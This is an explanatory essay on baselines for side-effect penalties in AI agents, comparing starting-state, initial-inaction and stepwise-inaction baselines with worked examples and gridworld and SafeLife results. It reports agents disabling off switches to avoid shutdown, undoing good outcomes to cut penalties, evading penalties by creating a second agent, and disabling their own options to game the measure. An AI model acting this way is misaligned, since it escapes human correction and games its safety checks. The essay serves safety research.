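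Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* illustrates the extent to which coarser features can help. A system has to cool a data center, either in the normal way or by starting an ice age. Both disturb the air molecules equally, but a measure based on average temperatures easily distinguishes them. In a second version, normal cooling shifts some hurricanes to empty land of little economic value, while a more effective plan sends them to industrial countries so that those countries stop emitting greenhouse gases. The total number of hurricanes is about the same, so the measure has to take into account where people live or what the storms destroy to distinguish the plans.

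The physical size of a side effect doesn't measure how much it matters to people. Naiff and Goel describe a system that learns its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Krakovna suggested describing the world as coarsely as possible while keeping every difference that matters to people. Such a description could leave out the positions of molecules in a vase but would have to include its color if someone prefers green vases to red ones. Applying this rule requires knowing what people care about.

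Armstrong and Levinstein tried to reduce the problem by comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. Let X mean that the system is on and ¬X that it is off, and let V be one possible set of values for all the coarse variables. Their penalty is the largest difference for any V:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

If the system can't predict how its actions will affect the weather, the probabilities stay about the same and the penalty R stays small. The paper's example is a system that serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits, after which he votes for Alice instead of Bob and decides the election. If the system can't foresee this, Alice's chance of winning might be 50% with or without it, a difference of 0. If it can, her chance might be 95% with the system and 50% without, a difference of 0.45. The penalty therefore depends on what the system can foresee, even when the breakfast and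 the election result are the same.

Armstrong and Levinstein thought the breakfast should count as low impact, since many small things could have swung such a close election. Filan was less sure, because a system allowed to tip many close outcomes could gain a lot of influence over important matters.

*Low impact* also raises the worry that a penalty on foreseeable effects might permit a system to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Whether it does depends on which variables the penalty measures. Suppose the poison gives each of 1,000 residents an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill. A penalty that checks each resident separately finds that the chance of illness rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, while one that checks whether anyone in the town is ill finds a rise from 0 to about 63%.

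Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed a measure that needs no list of variables. It is the amount of evidence from the future that an ideal reasoner would need to tell, at odds of about ten to one, whether the system was ever on. They argued that someone who lived in nineteenth-century London probably had very little impact if no trace of them remains. The measure doesn't require anyone to decide which differences matter, but it could rate a secret murder as a smaller impact than a new monument because the murder left fewer traces.

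### Harm the system could have prevented

Even with the right features and perfect predictions, a designer who uses this baseline accepts that the system's impact excludes harm that would have happened anyway. The future-task paper says explicitly that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but that these "don't count as side effects" because the agent doesn't cause them. When a commenter asked whether impact measures distinguish letting someone die from other kinds of inaction, Vika replied that if someone dies while nobody has deployed the agent, "it's not the agent's responsibility".

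She also stressed that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. That is a good defense of the baseline as a prediction, but it leaves open whether a system is to blame for not helping when it could have, a question philosophers have long disputed about people.

Suppose a robot carrying a box passes a pool in which a child is drowning. The child would have died if the robot had never acted, so walking on adds nothing to the penalty. If the measure counts only losses, a rescue adds nothing either, but it takes time away from delivering the box, which is what the robot is rewarded for. A measure that also counts gains would penalize the rescue, just as it would penalize saving the vase on the conveyor belt.

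## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

The longer an agent works, the more the real world differs from one in which it never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this growing difference by comparing, at every step, the likely result of the agent's next action with the likely result of doing nothing (the no-op) at that moment. Both futures include the same effects from the agent's earlier actions, so those effects cancel out.

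*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline as part of attainable utility preservation (AUP). Its motivating example is a factory robot whose designers have written the wrong reward. The designers can correct the reward later, but that won't undo the damage if the robot has already broken an expensive machine. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected reward. Nobody knows that reward in advance, so AUP has the agent preserve its ability to pursue a range of other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects.

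### How the penalty works

The designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For goal i, the value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

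Here λ is the penalty weight, and scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward would double both the penalty and the scale, so their ratio would stay the same.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, arranging flowers in a vase and reaching the window. If it does nothing this step, their values are 0.9 and 0.8. If it knocks over the vase on its way across the room, they are 0 and 0.85. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 and the scale is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the action reduces the robot's reward by about 0.56λ. An action that left the robot unable to pursue any of its auxiliary goals would reduce its reward by exactly λ, because the penalty would equal the scale.

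The robot is also penalized for getting closer to the window, since the formula counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains so that the agent would be penalized for avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would then leave it better able to pursue almost every goal than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

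### Why offsetting no longer pays

The no-op always has a penalty of zero, because the two terms in the formula are then identical. No action has a penalty below zero, so an agent can't reduce the penalty it has already received by undoing an earlier action.

With the initial inaction baseline, the agent in the earlier example gained by killing the cured patient. With the stepwise baseline, it loses 2 points once, when it cures the patient. A year later, the patient will stay alive if the agent does nothing, so leaving them alone brings no penalty. Killing them would lose the agent 1 point for effort and another 2 points as a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues explained that the agent receives the penalty for each change only once, when it receives the reward for that change.

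The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to interfere. The person will eat the sandwich if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for letting them eat it.

But the same calculation that protects the patient also removes the agent's reason to clean a river it has polluted. The agent loses 2 points for the pollution, and from then on the polluted river is the baseline. If it cleans the river, it loses 1 point for the effort and, if the measure also penalizes gains, 2 more points.

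### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still whole, as it would have been if the agent had held on. When the vase reaches the pavement, it breaks whatever the agent does in that step, so comparing states one step ahead never detects the breakage.

Q-values include later effects, but they don't fully solve the problem, because each is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step on. Turner and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that people will shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on, and the discount factor in their experiments was 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent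 could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty before scaling is only 1. If the agent kept doing nothing, people would shut it down, and the difference would be 250.

The proposed solution is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from some point onward. The agent predicts two futures, one in which it takes the action and then only no-ops, and one in which it takes only no-ops. The dropped vase is broken in the first and whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go. In the off-switch case, the agent is still running in the first future and shut down in the second.

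Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues took a weighted average over the whole rollout instead:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ V(state after k steps of doing nothing)

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and γ is 0.9. If the vase breaks after two steps, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The value would be 1 if the agent had held on, so the difference is 0.81. If the vase took 20 steps to break, the difference would be only 0.12. The designer's choice of γ therefore strongly affects how much slow harms count, such as a leaking tank.

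Lindner and colleagues objected to the assumption that the agent stops acting after its current step. Under that assumption, an agent considering a jump has to evaluate it as if it could do nothing about its landing. They suggested that the rollout could follow the agent's current policy instead.

### The red light

In 2020, Krakovna gave an example of a problem that rollouts don't solve. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward on arrival. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent does something, so the no-op means driving on. Partway along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

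1. At A, the agent considers accelerating. In the rollout that follows, the car drives through the red light and hits the pedestrian. In the rollout without acceleration, the car stays at A. The agent therefore pays for the collision when it sets off, whether or not the collision later happens.
2. Near the light, the agent considers driving on. This is now the no-op, so the penalty is 0.
3. The agent also considers braking. In the baseline the car is about to hit the pedestrian, so braking changes the outcome. If the measure counts only losses, braking adds no penalty. If it counts all changes, the agent pays for saving the pedestrian.

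Suppose arriving earns 20 points, the penalty for a collision is 10 points, and braking loses 1 point for the delay. The table shows the agent's total for each plan, assuming the penalty under the initial inaction baseline applies once, at the end.

| Baseline | Drive through the light | Brake and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting all changes | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 − 10 − 1 = −1 |
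| Initial inaction | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

With either stepwise version, the agent does better by running the light. With the initial inaction baseline, the reference is a car still parked at A and an unhurt pedestrian, so the agent does better by braking.

Raising the penalty weight wouldn't make the stepwise agent brake, because both of its plans include the same penalty for the collision. A high enough weight would keep the car at A instead. Changing the rollout policy, as Lindner and colleagues proposed, wouldn't be enough either, because driving on would still be the no-op when the car reached the light.

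The stepwise penalty encourages an agent that foresees the pedestrian to wait until the crossing is clear before leaving. But on a long road, a car that nobody controls after its first acceleration will eventually hit something, no matter when it leaves.

### Which effects an agent should undo

Krakovna concluded that there is a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Braking at the light is a form of offsetting, since it undoes the earlier acceleration. If the baseline gives an agent no reason to undo its past actions, the agent has no reason to reverse the patient's cure, but it also has no reason to stop for the pedestrian, or to close a front door it opened on the way out. Rollouts penalize a delayed effect before it happens, which can discourage the agent from starting something harmful, but they don't give it a reason to prevent the harm once the process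 has started.

Because of this trade-off, she went back to the initial inaction baseline and proposed rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. She thought it reasonable to rely on the task reward for this, because describing what the agent should do is much easier than listing everything it should not do.

Lindner and colleagues' objections to this remedy also apply to cars. For example, a taxi that drives all day never reaches a state in which its task is done.

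They concluded that designers need a new baseline, and they sketched one using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not undo the effects of reaching the goal but could undo anything else. The patient's survival is an effect of the cure, so the agent would not reverse it. The car's speed comes before its arrival at B, so the agent could brake.

They acknowledged that this works only for tasks with a distinct goal state. It could also preserve harmful results of reaching the goal. If the goal is a running power plant, the plant's waste follows from the goal, so the agent would have to leave the waste where it is.

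Naiff and Goel described a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for the same period. If the plan extends past the red light, the agent has a reason to brake. The comparison still misses effects that appear after the period ends, and the agent may offset wanted effects during the period. Naiff and Goel thought short-term offsetting might not be too bad, since they worried mainly about the agent reversing old changes.

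### Agents that change their own baseline

Armstrong raised a different problem in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He argued that the stepwise baseline makes an agent time-inconsistent. Such an agent's preferences differ from those of its future self, so it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. It can also be exploited, losing reward to its environment and getting nothing in return.

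A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, and the route to its task takes it past the button. The value of this goal is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.9 as the robot passes the button and falls to 0.2 by the time it arrives. Ignoring the scale and the small loss of value from waiting, the robot's penalty is 0.4 for the rise plus 0.7 for the fall, or 1.1 in total. Now suppose it first disables the arm it would use to press the button. The value drops to 0 at once, for a penalty of 0.5. It then incurs no further penalty, because it can't press the button whether it moves or not. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot would give up as much as 0.6 points of reward to disable its arm.

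Armstrong extended the argument to the initial inaction and starting-state baselines, so it gives a designer little reason to choose one baseline over another. His follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, addresses why this result occurs when an agent that simply maximizes reward ought to be time-consistent. Whether the agent counts as consistent depends on how the modeler describes the restriction. It counts as inconsistent if disabling the arm removes actions from its list, but consistent if disabling the arm puts the robot in a new state where those actions have no effect. The robot disables its arm under both descriptions, so formal consistency offers little reassurance.

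An agent may also evade the penalty by creating a second agent. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argued that this can undermine any impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, including the comparison of billions of coarse variables that he and Levinstein had proposed. Once the second agent exists, whatever it would do if the first agent did nothing is part of the baseline, so the first agent isn't penalized for it.

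The second agent would never have existed in the initial inaction baseline, so a measure based on the state of the world counts all of that agent's effects. A measure based only on what the first agent can do can still miss power that the second agent holds. Naiff and Goel pointed out that an agent could create the same problem by persuading a person to act for it, which is similar to Turner's worry about scapegoating.

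### Recent versions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of AUP in a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. Because the agent can't observe everything, it calculates the expected value of each auxiliary utility under its beliefs before and after the action. The impact penalty is the average absolute difference.

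Nayebi calls the reference "symbolic inaction", an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is. The baseline is therefore the agent's belief about the current state, rather than a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The two baselines give the same result in Nayebi's one-round game, where only the agent and the person it assists can change anything. They would give different results in a kitchen where someone is about to eat a sandwich, because a comparison with the current state counts the eating as impact even though it would happen without the agent.

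Turner objected that comparing with the current state rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. Nayebi's ordering guards against this by making waiting for a person's approval the agent's strongest incentive, which the impact penalty is too weak to override.

For longer interactions, Nayebi does compare actions with a no-op. A number between 0 and 1 measures how much control over the agent people have lost. A corrigible agent may not make a move that raises this number's expected value above its level after a no-op. The comparison is made anew each round, so the baseline already includes any control people lost in earlier rounds.

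*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also compares each action with a reference action for the current state. The designer can define the reference action as deferring, doing nothing, or taking the least harmful option by some known measure.

### What the agent has already set going

Turner and colleagues explained what each baseline assumes about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suits them when the agent begins. The initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will make the world suit them. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes keep adjusting to the agent's actions, for instance because people respond to them.

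This assumption fits the ten-year-old footbridge from the earlier example, which is now part of normal life on the far bank. With the stepwise baseline, the robot has no reason to take it down. The assumption doesn't fit the pedestrian, who has had no time to adjust to a car that has just set off. Yet the baseline treats the moving car, like the bridge, as part of the normal course of events.

Two engineers can agree on a car's speed, a pedestrian's position and the task, but disagree about how long an agent remains responsible for stopping what it has started. The stepwise baseline sets that period at one time step, and a designer may have chosen the step's length only to suit the simulator.

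## One errand scored three ways, and the experiments that ranked the baselines

A front door can cause the same difficulty as the moving car. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that must open the door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. People would want the agent to close the door behind it.

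With the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it, just as the car gained nothing by braking. In the initial inaction baseline, the vase is intact, so closing the door lowers the penalty.

### An errand with a lamp and a sandwich

The following variation is a made-up illustration, not a case from the literature. A robot has to leave the house on an errand. Later in the day, a resident will eat the sandwich in the kitchen unless someone takes it away. A lamp in the hall will fall and break if the front door stays open, but not otherwise. The robot has three plans:

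- Plan A: open the door, go out and leave it open.
- Plan B: open the door, go out and close it.
- Plan C: do the same as in plan B, but also take the sandwich away so that it stays uneaten.

All three plans complete the errand and earn the same task reward. The penalty covers only the sandwich and the lamp, and adds 1 point for each that differs from the baseline. By evening, the sandwich is eaten and the lamp is broken under plan A, the sandwich is eaten but the lamp is intact under plan B, and both are intact under plan C.

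The starting-state baseline is how things stood in the morning, with the sandwich uneaten and the lamp whole. Under plan A, both end up different, for a penalty of 2. Under plan B, only the sandwich does, for a penalty of 1. Under plan C, neither does, so the penalty is 0.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the robot stays at home, the door stays shut and the resident eats, so the reference state has the sandwich eaten and the lamp intact. Plan A gets a penalty of 1 for the lamp, plan B gets 0, and plan C gets 1 for the sandwich.

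With the stepwise inaction baseline, each action needs its own pair of rollouts:

1. If the robot opens the door and then does nothing, the lamp breaks. If it doesn't open the door, the lamp stays whole. Opening the door adds 1.
2. If the robot closes the door, the lamp stays whole. If it does nothing at that moment, the lamp breaks. Closing the door adds 1.
3. If the robot takes the sandwich, the sandwich stays uneaten. If it does nothing, the resident eats it. Taking the sandwich adds 1.

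Plan A contains only the first of these actions, so its total is 1. Plan B totals 2 and plan C totals 3. Without rollouts, all three plans would total 0, because neither the lamp nor the sandwich changes at the moment the robot acts.

The designer could also count only losses, meaning a broken lamp that would have been whole in the baseline, or an eaten sandwich that would have been uneaten. The starting-state penalties stay the same, since all the changes were losses. With initial inaction, the saved sandwich in plan C is a gain, so the penalty falls from 1 to 0. With stepwise inaction, closing the door and taking the sandwich both produce gains, so only opening the door still counts.

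| Baseline and what counts | Plan A: leave door open | Plan B: close door | Plan C: close door, take sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, all changes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, all changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, all changes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Starting state, only losses | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, only losses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, only losses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

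When all changes count, the robot does best with plan C under the starting-state baseline, plan B under initial inaction and plan A under stepwise inaction. Counting only losses produces ties, but a small deduction for effort breaks them in favor of the same plans. Suppose the penalty weight is 1, and closing the door and taking the sandwich each take 0.1 points off the robot's score. With initial inaction, the total deductions are 1 for plan A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C, so the robot chooses B. With stepwise inaction, they are 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so it chooses A.

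The house, the resident and the plans are the same in every row, so the differences in penalty come from the choice of baseline. That is the weakest claim about baselines, and it doesn't show which one is correct. Most people would probably want plan B, which counts in favor of initial inaction here, but that baseline also gave a system a reason to undo its cure for cancer.

### Sushi, a vase, a box and an off switch

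Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in a 2018 paper, revised in 2019. They trained agents in gridworlds using tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and took no random actions in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs, on a scale where 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired behavior.

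They combined each baseline with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the actual state. They also varied the discount factor, using 0.99 or 1 (no discounting), and whether the measures counted only losses or all changes. They tested attainable utility only with discounting.

In the sushi test, the agent has to cross a restaurant while a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agents took the dish off the belt. Both routes to the goal were equally long and moving did not reduce the reward, so even a tiny penalty was enough to make the agents interfere. With either inaction baseline, all the measures scored close to 1.

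Unreachability passed the sushi test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because of an artifact. The agent could never return the dish, the belt and itself to where they had started, so its penalty was always 1 and it had no reason to touch the dish. Krakovna said on AXRP that one would expect this measure to cause interference, but that this did not show up in the gridworld.

In the vase test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. All the penalties with a starting-state or stepwise baseline did well. With the initial inaction baseline, most penalties led to offsetting, where the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The exceptions were the undiscounted measures that counted only losses, because they don't penalize rescuing the vase. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses also avoided offsetting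 some of the time, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning.

In the box test, taking the shortest path to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. A slightly longer path left the box movable. With every baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility scored near 1, while unreachability scored 0. Unreachability gave both paths the same penalty because pushing the box either way made the baseline state unreachable.

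In the last test, the agent could disable its off switch and so reach its goal before someone ended the episode. Agents with any of the starting-state penalties left the switch alone. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it counted all changes. The researchers had no stepwise results because their method of calculating rollouts assumed a deterministic world, and this one was not deterministic.

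They concluded that the best performers were relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. But an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so these tests mainly measured whether a penalty introduced a new kind of misbehavior. In the box test, where an agent with no penalty scored 0 and a penalty could improve the score, changing the baseline made no difference.

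### Five more gridworlds

Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed one part of AUP at a time. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and the penalty used 30 randomly generated goals. The agents had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, running into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

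| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, initial inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The stepwise version that counted all changes was the only one to pass every test. The unpenalized agent passed the vase and pallet tests, while all three baselines protected the crate and the person equally well. The last row shows that even with a good baseline, the agent disabled the off switch when the measure ignored gains.

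The two studies got different off-switch results for the starting-state baseline. Agents using it left the switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' version of the test but disabled it in Turner and colleagues' version. The penalty weight may explain part of the difference. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and found that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights as high as 300 and kept whichever worked best. However, the two teams scaled their penalties differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable.

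The 2020 study by Krakovna and colleagues added harder puzzles, in which an agent collects coins from behind boxes that it can easily push into places where they get stuck. Agents given a bonus for being able to return to the starting state caused two side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle. A neural-network version of the agent with the future-task bonus averaged 0.53 and 1.04, respectively. These averages were the same with and without the initial inaction baseline, which made a difference only in the sushi restaurant.

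### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a much larger test built from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. There are also fragile green patterns nearby, and the task reward does not depend on them. Some levels also have spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random.

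Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple starting-state penalty because it doesn't require simulating what would have happened without the agent. The agent lost a fixed amount for each cell that changed from its starting value and got it back if it restored the cell. On levels without spawners, where the agent had to remove patterns, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to the green cells from 0.27 to 0.19, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 0.76 to 0.70.

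Spawners changed the result. In the removal task, a weight of 0.5 reduced green damage only from 0.28 to 0.23, while the side-effect score for yellow cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91, when random variation alone gives a score of about 0.1. The agents were destroying new yellow cells to bring the board closer to its starting state, and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. At a weight of 1.5, agents completed only about 1% of the task.

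*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compared a similar starting-state penalty with stepwise AUP on four SafeLife tasks. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. The percentages below compare AUP with an agent with no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects | Starting-state penalty compared with AUP |
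|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | also did well on side effects, but earned less reward |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | far fewer side effects, but earned less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | fewer side effects, but earned less reward |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | usually earned no reward |

On the spawner task, AUP also earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward. This fits the gridworld finding that a starting-state baseline works only when nothing else changes. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also measured deviation differently. AUP's penalty measured how well the agent could pursue another goal, while the other counted changed cells. Turner and colleagues attributed part of AUP's higher reward to this difference, since AUP hardly penalizes an agent for moving a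 crate that it can put back.

SafeLife's own side-effect score also uses a baseline. At the end of an episode, the program simulates the board for another 1,000 steps and compares the result with a board on which the agent never acted. The score is the earth mover's distance, roughly how much work it would take to turn one arrangement of cells into the other. This baseline matches the starting state for green patterns that stay still, but not for yellow cells. If Wainwright and Eckersley had used the starting state instead, an agent that cleared away new yellow cells would have looked careful.

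Marklund and colleagues observe that the side-effects literature uses baselines to measure impact and constrain agents, not as a standard of performance. But SafeLife also grades agents against the initial inaction baseline, so it isn't a neutral test of that baseline against the others. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility. They aimed only for a score that made sense in their game and matched human intuition, and they said that which baseline is best for training was an unsolved problem.

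Later researchers kept this way of grading. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect information to train a separate safety agent, and reported the end-of-episode score on levels the agents had not trained on. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh used the same score to compare learning algorithms in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. Their results show that when the reference is a world without the agent, an agent can get a good score by achieving very little. The safest agent scored 0.229 but passed only 4.3% of its levels, while an agent that passed 70.9% scored 0.243.

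### Hidden preferences as the pass mark

In the gridworlds, the experimenters decided in advance which behavior was right. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents with a hidden performance function that represented the designer's true preferences. Turner and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for finishing its task and subtracted 2 for the side effect, whether that was running into the person or wedging the crate in a corner. The agent could not see this subtraction either.

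Such an experiment can show that a baseline leads to the behavior the experimenters wanted, but it can't show that they wanted the right thing. Suppose the sushi has gone bad, so people want the agent to take it off the belt. If the penalties stayed the same, the agents would behave as before, but those that took the dish would now score 1 and those that let the customer eat it would score 0.

Krakovna and colleagues also used the hidden performance function to choose the penalty weight. For every penalty in every world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. The failures are convincing because a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights worked. The passes are weaker evidence because they show only that a suitable weight exists. A designer would need the hidden preferences to find it the same way, and if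 they could write those preferences down, they could put them straight into the reward.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead used the highest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural-network version. A designer could follow this procedure without knowing which side effects people mind, because it requires only the task reward. The experimenters still needed their own preferences to decide which behaviors to count as interference or side effects.

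### Krakovna's doubts about the vase test

The stepwise baseline's lead over initial inaction in the 2018 study came from the vase test. After Krakovna returned to the initial inaction baseline, she said on AXRP that she was "less excited about this specific test case".

Her main complaint was that the agent earned the reward once, for taking the vase off the belt, and lost nothing if the vase broke later. In the first version of the test, the agent kept putting the vase back and taking it off again to collect more reward. Krakovna stopped this by setting up the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

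She based her return to initial inaction on reasoning about cases like the open door, not on a new experimental ranking. The 2020 experiments compared the future-task bonus with and without an initial inaction baseline, but did not test a stepwise version. The test worlds included neither the door nor the rescued vase.

Some later work still uses the stepwise baseline, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which chooses it because it penalizes an action at most once and never penalizes doing nothing. Turner and colleagues gave the same two reasons in 2019. The baseline does have both properties, but neither gives an agent a reason to close the door.

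Krakovna's change of mind looks mostly like the ordinary correction of a poor test, though it could suggest that the researchers had been choosing the baseline by their values all along. She wanted the vase to stay whole both before and after she changed her mind. She learned that the reward described the task badly and that her tests had left out an important case. People with very different values could accept both points.

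The designer makes a value judgment when ranking the baselines. The table shows the sushi and vase results for discounted relative reachability, along with the behavior predicted from the same reasoning for the open door.

| Test and desired behavior | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: let the customer eat | fail | pass | pass |
| Rescued vase: leave it safe | pass | fail | pass |
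| Open door: close it | pass | pass | fail |

Each baseline fails one test, so the winner depends on which tests the researcher includes. Stepwise inaction wins with only the sushi and the vase, initial inaction with only the sushi and the door, and the starting state with only the vase and the door. With all three tests, the baselines tie. To break the tie, a designer has to decide whether it is worst for a robot to take someone's food, undo its own good work or leave a door open, and rerunning the experiments won't settle that.

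If a design passed all three tests, the designer wouldn't have to choose which failure to accept. Initial inaction should pass all three if it is paired with a reward that continues while the vase is whole and is large enough to outweigh the penalty. That would be a good technical reason to prefer it for tasks where a designer can write such a reward. For other tasks, the designer still has to make the choice.

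These tests also have answers that hardly anyone would dispute, which made it easy to write a performance function for them. The answer is less obvious in one SafeLife case. Burden and colleagues explain that an agent scores 0 if it leaves the green cells alone and 1 if it destroys them all. In one of their examples, the agent destroys four of seven green cells and scores 4/7. But an agent can also cause extra green cells to grow, which can raise its score above 1. They write that whether this is worse than destroying every green cell depends on what the cells represent and on "personal moral philosophy".

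## Baselines that say what the system should have done

Both inaction baselines depend on how the no-op is defined. Krakovna and colleagues assumed a no-op that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. That is harmless in a gridworld, but if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, switching it off for long enough causes a crash.

### What a system does when it does nothing

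Krakovna and colleagues used the winding road to show a weakness of their own method. If doing nothing would crash the car, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

Inaction rollouts hardly help. As in the earlier rollout calculation, let γ be 0.9, and let a full cup have a value of 1 and a spilled one a value of 0. If the car would crash two steps after the agent stopped steering, the full cup has a rollout value of only 0.19 in the baseline. Spilling it therefore adds 0.19 to the penalty, compared with 1 if the car in the baseline stayed on the road. Rollouts are also a poor measure of what steering achieves. If the agent steers around one bend and then does nothing, the car crashes at the next, so the predicted futures with and without that steering both contain a crash, and careful driving appears only to delay it.

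Lindner and colleagues argued that the baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction often isn't safe when a task needs continuous control. This objection applies more strongly to the stepwise baseline than to one in which the agent never acts, because the stepwise baseline compares each action with stopping partway through the task.

A system that people depend on is always in the middle of a task. In an invented example, a system assigns ambulances in a city that gets 200 emergency calls a day, and an ambulance normally reaches 190 of them in time. The system then changes its rule to save fuel, and the number reached in time falls to 175. The table compares that result with four things that "doing nothing" could mean.

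| If the system "does nothing" | Calls reached in time | The new rule's 175, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| It stops, and nobody takes over | 0 | 175 more |
| Dispatchers take over by telephone | 160 | 15 more |
| The city goes back to last year's software | 180 | 5 fewer |
| It leaves its usual rule in place | 190 | 15 fewer |

A penalty that counts only losses is zero in the first two rows and positive in the last two. Engineers could investigate which of the first three outcomes would happen if someone switched the system off. But if the city lays off its dispatchers because the system works so well, the outcome in the second row is no longer possible, and the likely result of switching off gets worse. As people come to depend on the system more, it can do more harm before it incurs any penalty. Since the no-op always has a stepwise penalty of zero, the system could also stop answering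 calls without that counting as impact.

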